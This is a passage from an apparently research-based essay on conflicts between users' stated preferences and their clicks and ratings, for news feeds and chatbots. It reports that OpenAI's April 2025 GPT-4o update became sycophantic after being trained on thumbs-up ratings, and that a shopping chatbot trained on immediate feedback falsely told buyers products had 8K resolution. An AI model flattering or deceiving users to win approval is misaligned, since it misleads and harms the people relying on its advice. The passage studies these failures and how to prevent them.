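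Four participants produced feeds much like the engagement-ranked one. Two did so on purpose, because they thought about what a social media company would want. The other two wanted to choose trustworthy, educational posts but didn't know which outlets were reliable, so their choices contradicted their stated values even though they weren't giving in to impulse.

### Stated interests and news reading

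Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, analysed records from a mobile news app from January to June 2026. The app let users select the news categories that interested them, and for 698 users Park could compare these selections with the articles they opened. The category a user clicked most was among their stated interests in 77.22% of cases, which suggests that people know what they like to read. But the mean overlap between the selected and clicked categories, measured by the Jaccard index, was only 0.2283.

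The index divides the number of categories that two sets share by the number that appear in either set. If $S$ is the set of stated interests and $R$ is the set of up to three categories the user clicked most, then

$$J = \frac{|S \cap R|}{|S \cup R|}$$

A score of 1 means the sets are identical, and 0 means they have nothing in common. Suppose a reader selects politics, sport, health and science, but mostly opens stories about politics, crime and celebrities. The sets share one category out of six, so $J$ is 1/6, or about 0.17. If politics is the category she clicks most, she still counts as a match under the first measure.

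The index can be low even when someone reads only stories from the categories she selected. A reader who selects ten categories and opens stories only from three of them scores 3/10. Someone who selects five and opens one story from those categories scores 1/5, the median in the study. The mean rises to 0.300 among users with at least five clicks and 0.310 among those with at least ten, so part of the mismatch comes from having too few clicks to judge. Park also counted 19 users with no stated interests as scoring 0, but leaving them out raises the mean only to 0.2347.

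Both measures need a comparison with chance, because some categories are popular with almost everyone. One category accounted for 69% of all clicks, so many users who selected it would have matched whatever their particular tastes. Park estimated chance in two ways:

| Stated interests compared with clicks | Most-clicked category matches | Mean Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 77.22% | 0.2283 |
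| Another user's, assigned at random | 61.54% | 0.161 |
| A random set of the same size, weighted by each category's popularity | 54.81% | 0.137 |

Users' own lists of interests predicted their clicks better than chance on both measures ($p < 0.001$). But a stranger's list would have matched in about 62% of cases. Using the user's own list raises this by 16 percentage points to about 78%, which is about two-fifths of the possible improvement.

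Much of the remaining gap could come from the app's layout. About 65% of clicks came from headline sections, where users may click a crime story because it is the day's main news. Of the clicks Park could check, only 11.29% were on articles recorded as personal recommendations that day. Clicks through category tabs fitted users' profiles better than clicks through headlines, but that is unsurprising because opening a tab means choosing a topic first.

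The records come from one app and show which articles people opened, not whether they read them or were glad they did. They include each user's current profile but not when it was changed. Someone who added crime to her interests in June, after months of opening crime articles, would appear to have predicted her own behaviour.

### How a stated preference can be wrong

People sometimes give answers that make them look good. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* (2008), Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau asked university graduates about their academic records, then checked the answers against the university's files. Graduates randomly assigned to a web form admitted more embarrassing facts, and answered more accurately, than those who spoke to a telephone interviewer. Preferences can't be checked against records, but people who exaggerate their grades might also exaggerate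 their interest in science news. Kim and colleagues tried to limit this by not labelling any posts as low quality and by having people choose for a fictional user, but a Facebook post from a fact-checking organisation is still easy to recognise as the respectable choice.

People can also state preferences without having to act on them. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) compared what people said they would pay with what they paid when the money was real. Across 28 studies, the median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, so hypothetical payments were typically about a third too high. Answers about how people would use apps may be just as inflated. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), about 70% of people surveyed said they would stop using a platform that kept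 recommending things that seemed interesting but turned out not to be. The researchers also analysed behaviour on shopping and video platforms, but those records came from different people, so they can't show whether anyone who said they would leave actually would.

A survey can mislead even if every answer is honest, because the people who respond may be unusual. Zou and colleagues recruited through a Chinese website for software developers, whose users may judge recommendations differently from other shoppers. In the Twitter audit, 53% of participants were under 35 and 56% were Democrats, compared with 33% and 43% of Twitter users in a national survey.

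People also choose which items to rate. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2007), Marlin, Zemel and colleagues had users of Yahoo's music service rate randomly selected songs. These songs received far fewer high ratings than songs users had chosen to rate. A system that learned only from voluntary ratings would therefore overestimate how much people like songs they haven't rated.

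Coarse categories can both create disagreements and hide them. A football fan who selects "sport" will seem inconsistent if she ignores tennis and rugby. But someone who selects "politics" and then opens an infuriating political story will seem consistent, even if she wishes she hadn't seen it. Broad averages can also hide disagreements. In the Twitter audit, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices across all tweets, and the researchers found the opposite preference only when they looked at political tweets separately. Park's data could likewise contain many disagreements that a comparison of categories would miss.

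Finally, a person may have no settled preference to report. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) offered students pairs of bets with almost equal average winnings. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Many students chose the safer bet but asked for a higher price to sell the riskier one. Of 173 students, 73% did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers using their own money in a Las Vegas casino, so a lack of real stakes doesn't explain it.

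Their explanation is that people think about a bet differently depending on how they respond. When they set a price, they start from the amount they could win and don't adjust enough for the odds. When they choose between bets, they give the odds more weight. Similarly, dividing coins could lead people to think about what a good feed should contain, while scrolling could lead them to notice whatever looks interesting. Coins and clicks could then disagree even if nobody acted impulsively, and neither would necessarily reveal a preference that existed before the task. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants doubted that people have stable preferences about news. One said that many users don't have a strong preference, and another that people might feel liberal on some days and not on others.

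### Interpreting a disagreement

Impulse is a likely explanation when people reject the same items they engaged with, and still reject them when asked in a different way. The political tweets in the Twitter audit are the best candidates for this explanation, because users judged particular tweets instead of broad topics, the tweets the algorithm favoured were unusually angry, and other experiments suggest that people hardly miss such content. To establish this, researchers would also need to record which of those tweets the same users engaged with and, ideally, whether they engaged with fewer when they had more time to decide.

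A poor question is a more likely explanation when the disagreement depends on how researchers word the question or score the answers. For example, a reader who opens only stories from her stated interests can still get a low Jaccard score, which measures overlap, if she selected many categories and read stories from only a few. If someone favours fact-checks when allocating coins but not when answering a differently worded question, her clicks aren't necessarily the misleading measure. Asking the same person twice, in different words and some weeks apart, would show how far her stated preference depends on the question, but it wouldn't correct an answer she always gives because it sounds respectable.

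The data often fit several explanations equally well. Suppose a reader selects science in a news app, then spends the week opening crime stories from the headlines. She may have given in to curiosity, read what the editors put in front of her, or selected science because it seemed like the right answer. She may also enjoy both and have had no reason to mention crime. Moving the crime stories off the front page would provide more evidence, because if she went looking for them, their position couldn't be the whole explanation. But if she stopped reading them, it still wouldn't be clear whether she had escaped a temptation or lost something she enjoyed.

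## Approval in the moment and judgement in hindsight

A user usually rates a chatbot's answer before she has acted on it. Her thumbs-up still seems to be better evidence of her preferences than a click, because she has read the answer and chosen to say what she thinks of it. Suppose Alice asks an assistant to help her word a difficult message to her sister. She can tell at once whether the draft sounds right, but not how her sister will take it, so her rating depends partly on a guess. The assistant may have influenced that guess by assuring her that her sister will take the message well.

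Lazar and colleagues include both information and self-control among their conditions for a considered preference. Alice lacks information, not self-control, so slowing her down wouldn't help much. She could think about her rating for ten minutes and still get it wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model was sycophantic: it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

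In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), dated 2 May, describes the training in more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful and whether users like it. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

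OpenAI hasn't published the weights it gave these signals, but an invented example shows how a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 1 and a flattering one at 0.6, while user ratings score them at 0.4 and 1. If user ratings make up a share $w$ of the total reward, then

$$\text{honest} = 1 - 0.6w, \qquad \text{flattering} = 0.6 + 0.4w$$

The honest answer scores higher until $w$ reaches 0.4. At 0.3 it leads by 0.82 to 0.72, and at 0.5 it trails by 0.70 to 0.80. The main signal still scores the honest answer higher by the same margin, but it no longer determines which answer has the higher total.

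OpenAI defends the ratings as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. That seems right, and it suggests that disapproval is better evidence than approval. People can often recognise a bad answer immediately, for example when code doesn't run, but they may give a thumbs-up to a pleasing answer that causes trouble later. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users rate answers, and add that those who do often hold extreme opinions.

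Wang and colleagues train on complaints that users make later in the conversation. They treat the answer that drew the complaint as the rejected one and have the model write a new answer as the preferred one. Complaints are fairly common. In about 89,000 ChatGPT conversations, a language model classified 12% as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction. Because complaints come a little later than a thumbs rating, they can reflect problems that users soon discover, such as broken code. But Alice's conversation will probably end before her sister replies, so this method would probably miss her sister's reaction.

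OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company now says this was the wrong decision. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. These reflect the same kind of immediate approval that OpenAI had just added to the training, so the trials were poorly suited to showing that this approval was misleading.

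Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to try some models with volunteers first. In its first account, OpenAI had said it was revising its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not explain in either account how it would measure that satisfaction.

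The company calls its diagnosis an early assessment, and outsiders can't check it. Restoring the old model removed every change at once, so the recovery doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Approval of bad advice

Experiments can isolate the effect of sycophancy better than a failed release can. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to take their side or not.

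Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were after sycophantic advice.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with advice labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
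| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People rated the sycophantic advice 9–15% higher in quality, trusted its source more and were more willing to return to it. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% apologised or admitted fault after sycophantic advice, compared with 75% after critical advice. Telling people that the advice came from an AI system made them rate it lower, but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement. A developer who saw only the ratings might wrongly conclude that telling users had made them less susceptible to the advice.

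The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the gap may therefore exist because critical advice made people doubt themselves. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some people who refused to apologise may have been right. Cheng and colleagues found that people approve of advice that makes them more certain and less conciliatory. But they asked about intentions straight after the advice and didn't follow people up, so we don't know whether people later regretted taking it.

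Such advice was common in the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested, which included versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts where the Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Rates may differ in models released since then.

### Ratings from people who acted on the advice

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study largely from Anthropic, looked in conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, for signs of what people did next. The researchers used Claude itself to flag conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning they might lead someone to form false beliefs, adopt the assistant's moral judgement in place of their own, or hand over decisions that depend on their values. The most common severe form, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations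 from December 2025.

In a separate sample, users had rated more than 500,000 conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation.

The pattern changed when the text suggested that the harm had actually happened. If users had acted against their own values or adopted a moral judgement that wasn't theirs, the share of thumbs-ups was well below average. Typically, they had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. But if users had adopted a false belief, the share stayed above average. Some had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of elaborate conspiracies they had come to believe in,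 and most still believed in them.

The data can't show that people like such advice until they try it, because Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations, not the same person's ratings before and after acting. They also identified harmful actions partly by looking for expressions of regret. Someone who sent the drafted message and was delighted with the result wouldn't have counted, so ratings in this group were almost certain to be low. The classifications are also rough. More than 95% of Claude's severity ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels.

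The result for false beliefs is more informative because the selection doesn't explain it. These people had acted on their false beliefs, sometimes with harmful results, and still tended to approve. Asking for feedback later won't help if the person hasn't discovered the mistake by then.

The researchers also tested whether a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also favoured the disempowering answers that users seemed to like. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to pick the best from larger and larger sets of answers. If the model had favoured disempowering answers, it would have picked them more often as the sets grew, but the rate barely changed. The preference model was less biased than the thumbs ratings, but it didn't correct the problem.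 The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, so a small effect in either direction is hard to rule out.

### What developers say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want more than immediate approval. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 tells Claude to give weight to people's long-term wellbeing and to avoid sycophancy. It accepts reliance on Claude that people would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude needn't teach her. But it should act differently if she has said she wants to improve her skills. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, tells them not to be sycophantic, on the grounds that an assistant exists to help people, not to flatter them.

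The constitution's test of endorsement on reflection resembles the definitions of a considered preference compared earlier, and it doesn't specify how much reflection is enough. Even a precise aim wouldn't guarantee that a model follows it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April update, and OpenAI concluded that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own" without strong evaluations. The Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied took place before Anthropic published its constitution, so they can't show whether the constitution works.

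A company could randomly assign users to different versions of a model and ask them weeks later how its advice turned out. Sharma and colleagues recommend randomised trials, interviews with users, and studies that follow people across several conversations.

### Learning from simulated consequences

Following up real users is slow, and letting bad advice run its course in order to learn from it would be unethical. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose simulating the consequences instead. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation:

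1. A user, real or simulated, asks the assistant for advice and decides what to do.
2. A language model acting as a simulator works out what would follow from that decision.
3. An evaluator sees both the conversation and the outcome, then judges how good the assistant's service was.
4. The developer trains the assistant on these judgements, using either a reward model and reinforcement learning or DPO.

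Only the second step is new, but it changes what the assistant can gain by misleading people. Let $U$ be how well things turn out for the user and $s$ the true state of the world, such as which features a product has. The user's state of mind after the conversation is $z$, and $b$ is what she then believes about $s$. The simulator has its own beliefs, $P^W$. Roughly, the two kinds of feedback measure

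$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}[U]$$

An assistant can raise the foresight value just by making the user more optimistic, but it can raise the hindsight value only by changing what she does.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer has it. Buying a set that meets her requirement at the best price is worth 1 to her, buying one that doesn't meet it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If a chatbot falsely tells her that one of the sets has 8K, and she is 90% sure that this is true, she expects $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ from buying it. If the chatbot tells the truth, she buys nothing and expects 0. Immediate feedback therefore favours the lie. Once she has bought the television and found that it lacks 8K, she values the outcome at −1, so feedback given in hindsight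 favours the truth, which would have left her at 0.

Liang and colleagues trained small language models as shopping assistants, using a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, in place of human evaluators. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the simulated shoppers' real utility fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and utility rose together.

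They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked a chatbot about products whose features were hidden, and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. All participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

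| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally happy with both chatbots until they found out what they had bought. With about 100 people using each chatbot, the difference in first ratings could easily be due to chance, but the other three differences are very unlikely to be ($p < 0.001$ for each).

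People who gave higher first ratings to the chatbot trained on hindsight also tended to get better results, but the researchers found no significant link for the other chatbot. Immediate approval may be a reasonable guide to the quality of advice only when the advice is honest, and a developer can't tell from the approval whether it is.

The study is good evidence that hindsight feedback can make a chatbot more truthful about products. It is much weaker evidence about considered preferences, because the researchers told people what to want, so nobody could decide afterwards that 8K resolution hadn't mattered. The benefit also seems smaller outside shopping. On a benchmark where lower scores mean less sycophancy, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate feedback 0.700 and the one trained on hindsight feedback 0.667.

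### When the simulation is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator still helps, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the user, so the assistant gains nothing by distorting the user's expectations. Suppose the simulator wrongly reports, at random, that the television has 8K in a fraction $e$ of cases. The lie then earns $2e - 1$ on average. Telling the truth earns 0, so the lie does better only if the simulator is wrong more than half the time.

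Consistent errors are more dangerous. If the simulator always evaluates a particular brand as if it had 8K when it doesn't, an assistant can earn reward by persuading people to buy that brand. The assistant can't change how the simulator evaluates the brand, but it can influence which purchase is evaluated. Training would tend to find such errors, just as it finds answers that a reward model overrates.

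A television's resolution is easy to look up, so a shopping simulator can avoid most of these errors. Predicting how Alice's sister will react is much harder, especially for a simulator that has heard only Alice's side. A sycophantic language model might predict that the sister will come round, and the assistant would then learn to encourage Alice to send the message. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

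### The biases of hindsight

Even with a perfect simulation, the evaluator would still have to judge the advice, and knowing the outcome can distort that judgement. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to assess a doctor's decision to perform a heart operation with an 8% risk of death. Students judged the decision more favourably when they read that the patient had survived than when they read that he had died, although the doctor had known the same facts in both versions.

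An assistant that learned from a single such rating could lose reward for sensible advice and gain it for reckless advice that happened to work. Collecting more ratings would partly solve this. If the operation succeeds 92 times in 100, good ratings will far outnumber bad ones across many patients. A simulator can also run the same decision repeatedly, whereas Alice sends her message only once. But averaging works poorly for rare disasters. If a piece of advice kills one person in 10,000, a follow-up survey of 1,000 people will probably find that everyone who took it was satisfied.

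People may also come to like an option more because they chose it. Jack Brehm (1956), in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, had women rate household items and then choose one of two to keep. Afterwards, they rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that this could happen even if no one's preferences had changed, because a choice also reveals preferences that the first ratings measured imprecisely. So it is unclear how much of Brehm's result was rationalisation. If the effect is real, people will tend to rate an assistant's recommendation too highly after following it.

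Regret may be more credible than approval, because people have reason to defend their own decisions. But someone who regrets a decision can also protect their self-image by blaming the assistant. Some regretful users in the Claude study complained that the assistant had made them "do stupid things", which may be a fair criticism or an excuse.

Randomly assigning people to two versions of an assistant would help with both biases. Luck and rationalisation would affect both groups, so the difference between the groups' later ratings would be more trustworthy than either group's ratings alone. The comparison could still mislead if one version were more persuasive and left its users more committed to their choices. Rewarding later approval could teach an assistant to produce that commitment.

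These biases don't make immediate approval better informed. Hindsight is most useful when people change their minds because of a fact the assistant could have given them at the time, such as the resolution of a television. A follow-up should therefore cover why someone's opinion changed as well as whether it did. If Alice thinks worse of her message because she has learned that her sister was ill that week, the advice may still have been reasonable. If she rereads the draft and finds it cruel, the assistant could have told her so before she sent it.

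## Weighting stated preferences against observed behaviour

People who use an app produce clicks, ratings and sometimes written requests. A system that learns from all of these has to combine them when they conflict, usually by giving each signal a weight. Each weight reflects an assumption about how reliable the signal is, meaning how much more likely it is to come from someone with one preference than from someone with another.

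A hypothetical news app offers short clips and long reports. One user chooses clips 8 times out of 10, but tells the app once that she wants long reports. The app starts by assuming she is equally likely to prefer either.

Suppose people click the type they prefer 70% of the time. Her ten clicks then favour clips by

$$\frac{0.7^8 \times 0.3^2}{0.3^8 \times 0.7^2} \approx 161 \text{ to } 1$$

But clips may also tempt people who would rather read reports. If people who want reports still click clips 60% of the time, and people who prefer clips click them 70% of the time as before, the same ten clicks favour clips by only

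$$\frac{0.7^8 \times 0.3^2}{0.6^8 \times 0.4^2} \approx 1.9 \text{ to } 1$$

If someone who wants reports is four times as likely to make her statement as someone who prefers clips, the statement divides the odds that she prefers clips by four.

| How often people who want reports click clips | Odds for clips, from her clicks | Probability that she prefers clips, after her statement |
|---|---|---|
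| 30% | 161 to 1 | 0.98 |
| 60% | 1.9 to 1 | 0.33 |
| 70% | 1 to 1 | 0.20 |

Her clicks and her statement are the same in every row. To choose a row, the app needs an estimate of how often people who want reports click clips. Clicks alone can't provide it, because they don't show how reliably they reflect what people want. The figure of four is also an assumption. If most people claim to want long reports because it sounds serious, her statement should count for less.

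More clicks won't correct a wrong choice of row, and they can even make the result worse because clicks are plentiful and statements are rare. Another 90 clicks in the same proportion would raise the odds in the 60% row from 1.9:1 to roughly 700:1, and her one statement would hardly matter. That calculation treats the clicks as independent, which they wouldn't be if she made most of them while tired on the same train journey each evening.

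### A reliability for each kind of signal

The reward-rational choice framework of Jeon and colleagues, which treats every signal as a choice, has a place for these assumptions because it gives each signal its own rationality parameter. If the signals are independent once we know what the person wants, the probability of seeing all of them is

$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{\beta_i r(c_i)}}{\sum_{c \in C_i} e^{\beta_i r(c)}}$$

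Here $c_i$ is the option she picked in signal $i$, $C_i$ is the set she picked it from, and $r(c)$ is the reward of whatever option $c$ stands for. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses the same framework for six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations.

In the clips-and-reports example, suppose she likes one type a point better than the other. Clicks that match her preferences 70% of the time have a $\beta$ of about 0.85, and a statement with four-to-one odds of matching them has a $\beta$ of about 1.39. The statement therefore has the weight of about 1.6 clicks. She clicked clips six more times than reports, so the clicks easily outweigh the statement.

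This framework can represent careless clicking, but not temptation. Lowering $\beta$ makes clicks more random, but as long as $\beta$ is above zero, a click on a clip still counts in favour of clips by as much as a click on a report counts against them. No value of $\beta$ describes people who want reports and click clips 60% of the time. Setting $\beta$ to 0.11 gives the right odds of 1.9 to 1 for the user with eight clip clicks, but the wrong odds for a user who clicked six clips and four reports. Her clicks are exactly what we would expect from someone who wants reports, and on the 60% assumption they favour reports by 1.25 to 1. With $\beta$ at 0.11, they favour clips by 1.25 to 1.

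Ghosal and colleagues tested how far a fitted $\beta$ can compensate for systematic errors like this. They simulated people who were short-sighted, people who attended mainly to the most intense moments, and people who were too optimistic or pessimistic. Fitting $\beta$ led to better results than setting it to 1 for the first two groups, but not for the optimists and pessimists. A learner that knew the exact bias often did much better still. For some strong biases, all the reward functions they sampled fitted the behaviour about equally well, so even unlimited data wouldn't have let the learner identify the right one.

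The best value of $\beta$ also depends on the kind of feedback. In one study, seven people taught a system which squares of a grid to prefer, by comparing routes and by steering a route themselves with deliberately slippery controls. Their comparisons were nearly always right, unlike their steering. Estimating a separate $\beta$ for each kind of feedback improved what the system learned from the steering but not from the comparisons. Separate estimates helped most when the system could also choose which kind of feedback to ask for.

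Ghosal and colleagues estimated $\beta$ by telling people what to aim for, and they acknowledge that this may be difficult in other settings. A news app could ask people to pretend that they want long reports and count how often they click on clips, but people pretending at a desk may not feel the same pull towards clips as they would when tired on a train.

Ghosal and colleagues advise guessing low when unsure of $\beta$, because overestimating it does more damage than underestimating it. Even if a person makes no mistakes, her true reward function remains one of the best-fitting ones at a low $\beta$. This advice is sensible for a single kind of signal, but it is less clear how to apply it to two conflicting signals, because lowering the $\beta$ for clicks gives the person's statement relatively more weight. In one of their simulations, comparisons were much more reliable than demonstrations,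 and using a default $\beta$ of 1 for both led the system to ask for the wrong kind of feedback.

Jeon and colleagues point out that people choose how to give feedback, which is another reason to question the formula's assumption of independence. Someone who writes to the app when she could have just scrolled past the clips may be indicating that scrolling past them wasn't enough. They propose treating that decision as a further choice with its own $\beta$. They also warn that if the model of the person is wrong, a system that keeps adapting to her may end up with a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

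### Combining surveys with real choices

Economists face a similar problem when they have both survey answers and records of what people did. In joint estimation, they usually assume that people make the same trade-offs in both, and give each source a scale parameter. This parameter works like $\beta$, since a source with less random variation has a larger scale and its observations get more weight.

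Suppose the news app estimates how its users trade depth against length. In the click data, an extra point of depth raises an item's score by 0.4 and an extra minute lowers it by 0.2. In a survey where users choose between item descriptions, the figures are 0.8 and 0.4. A point of depth is worth two minutes in both sources, so the trade-off is the same, but the survey has twice the scale. Here the data determine the relative weights, and more data will correct a poor estimate of them.

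If the survey figures were 0.8 and 0.1, a point of depth would be worth eight minutes in the survey and two in the clicks. No scale parameter can reconcile those figures. More data would make the conflict clearer but wouldn't show which source to believe. If an analyst still fitted one trade-off to both sources, the estimate would be close to that of whichever source had more observations and less noise. For an app with millions of clicks and a few thousand survey answers, that is likely to be the clicks.

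*Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) does not rely on the shared trade-off. It argues that survey answers can be useful even when people badly misjudge what they will do, because the answers sort people into types. For example, someone who reports a 90% chance of taking a job at any wage differs from someone who reports 90% at a high wage and 10% at a low one, even if both are exaggerating.

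They apply this to the effect of poor health on work. People in poor health may differ from others in ways that also affect whether they work, such as how much they value leisure, so a direct comparison could mislead. In 2016, the US Health and Retirement Study asked some people under 65 how likely they were to be working two years later under different states of health. In 2018 it recorded their actual health and whether they were working. Let $D$ be 1 for someone out of work and 0 otherwise, $X$ her health and $P$ her set of survey answers. The share of people who would be out of work if everyone had health $x$ is then

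$$\mu(x) = \int E[D \mid X = x, P = p] \, dF_P(p)$$

The calculation finds, for each set of answers, the share out of work among people who gave those answers and really had health $x$. It then averages these shares, weighting each by how common that set of answers is in the whole population.

Taken at face value, the survey answers implied that poor health raises the probability of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Estimates from people's actual choices were smaller, and estimates combining both sources were close to the choice-based ones. If the method's assumptions hold, the gap between what people expected and what they did mattered more here than hidden differences between the sick and the healthy.

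This method doesn't need a weight because it is meant to explain behaviour and uses statements only to compare similar cases. That makes sense for predicting retirement. In the news app, it could estimate how often people would click clips under a different layout, but that wouldn't settle the dispute over whether the user's clicks or her statement should guide the app.

The method also fails if the survey answers don't separate the types. Méango and colleagues give the example of someone who has little taste for work but answers just as a keen worker would, to make a good impression. Surveying more people wouldn't solve this, because the two types would still give the same answers.

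Often the surveys and the records cover different people, sometimes on purpose, so that answering questions doesn't influence anyone's decisions. Researchers then know how common each answer is and how common each choice is, but not which answers go with which choices. Méango and colleagues prove that the data in this case generally give only a range for $\mu(x)$, and they derive the narrowest range that their assumptions allow. A simpler and sometimes wider version is

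$$E[D \mid X = x] \pm \text{TV}_x$$

where $\text{TV}_x$ is the share of survey answers that would have to change for people with health $x$ to have the same spread of answers as everyone else. If 60% of people in poor health are out of work and $\text{TV}_x$ is 0.1, the share lies between 50% and 70%. Surveying more people would locate the ends of the range more precisely but wouldn't bring them together. To narrow it, researchers need different information, such as other characteristics that both datasets record, or a good reason to assume that people who expect to stop working are likelier to do so.

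### How platforms set their weights

A platform can often match survey answers to accounts, but it has far too few answers to rank everyone's feed with them directly. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe what platforms do instead, based on public evidence and a one-day workshop with people from seven large platforms. The core of a ranking algorithm is typically a weighted sum:

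$$\text{score}(u, i) = \sum_k w_k f_k(u, i)$$

Each $f_k$ predicts something about user $u$ and item $i$, such as the probability that $u$ will click $i$, and $w_k$ is the weight on that prediction. To include stated preferences, the platform asks a small random sample of users about particular items, such as whether a post was worth their time. It then trains a model to predict how any user would answer about any item, and adds the predicted answer to the sum. Five of the seven platforms already used such surveys.

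Predictions of users' answers can be poor. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. A system that gives this term a large weight is therefore still relying on a rough guess about what the user would say. More answers should improve the guess, though several platforms found that accuracy varied between users and between topics such as cats and politics.

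Better predictions don't help if the platform asks the wrong question. Participants found that asking whether someone likes a post and asking whether it is good for the world can give quite different results. They also found it hard to get answers below 4 on a five-point scale, partly because "worth your time" is a low bar. Some platforms tried different wordings until the answers correlated with their existing measures of quality. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a platform can use this approach to find a harmless-sounding question that justifies a more controversial change. The survey is then hardly independent evidence of what users want, because the platform chose the question to get those answers.

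Platforms often want the weights that keep the most users coming back over the long term, but these are hard to estimate. Each experiment has to be large and long, so a platform can try only a few combinations of weights. Past data are plentiful, but the people who saw different rankings also differed in other ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the rankings.

Short experiments can be misleading. When YouTube gave less prominence to trashy and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and risen after three months. Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. Platforms typically test a feature for one to two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. In both the YouTube and Facebook cases, a test that short might well have favoured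 the ranking that did worse in the end.

More data can correct such a mistake if the platform waits long enough, but only by the platform's own standard of whether people return, and people also return out of habit. A platform could instead choose weights by their effect on reported satisfaction, but workshop participants agreed that most ranking changes move satisfaction too little to detect reliably. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.01 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, a platform would need survey answers from about 157,000 people in each group, and would have to repeat this for every set of weights it wanted to compare.

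### Calibrating against one trusted signal

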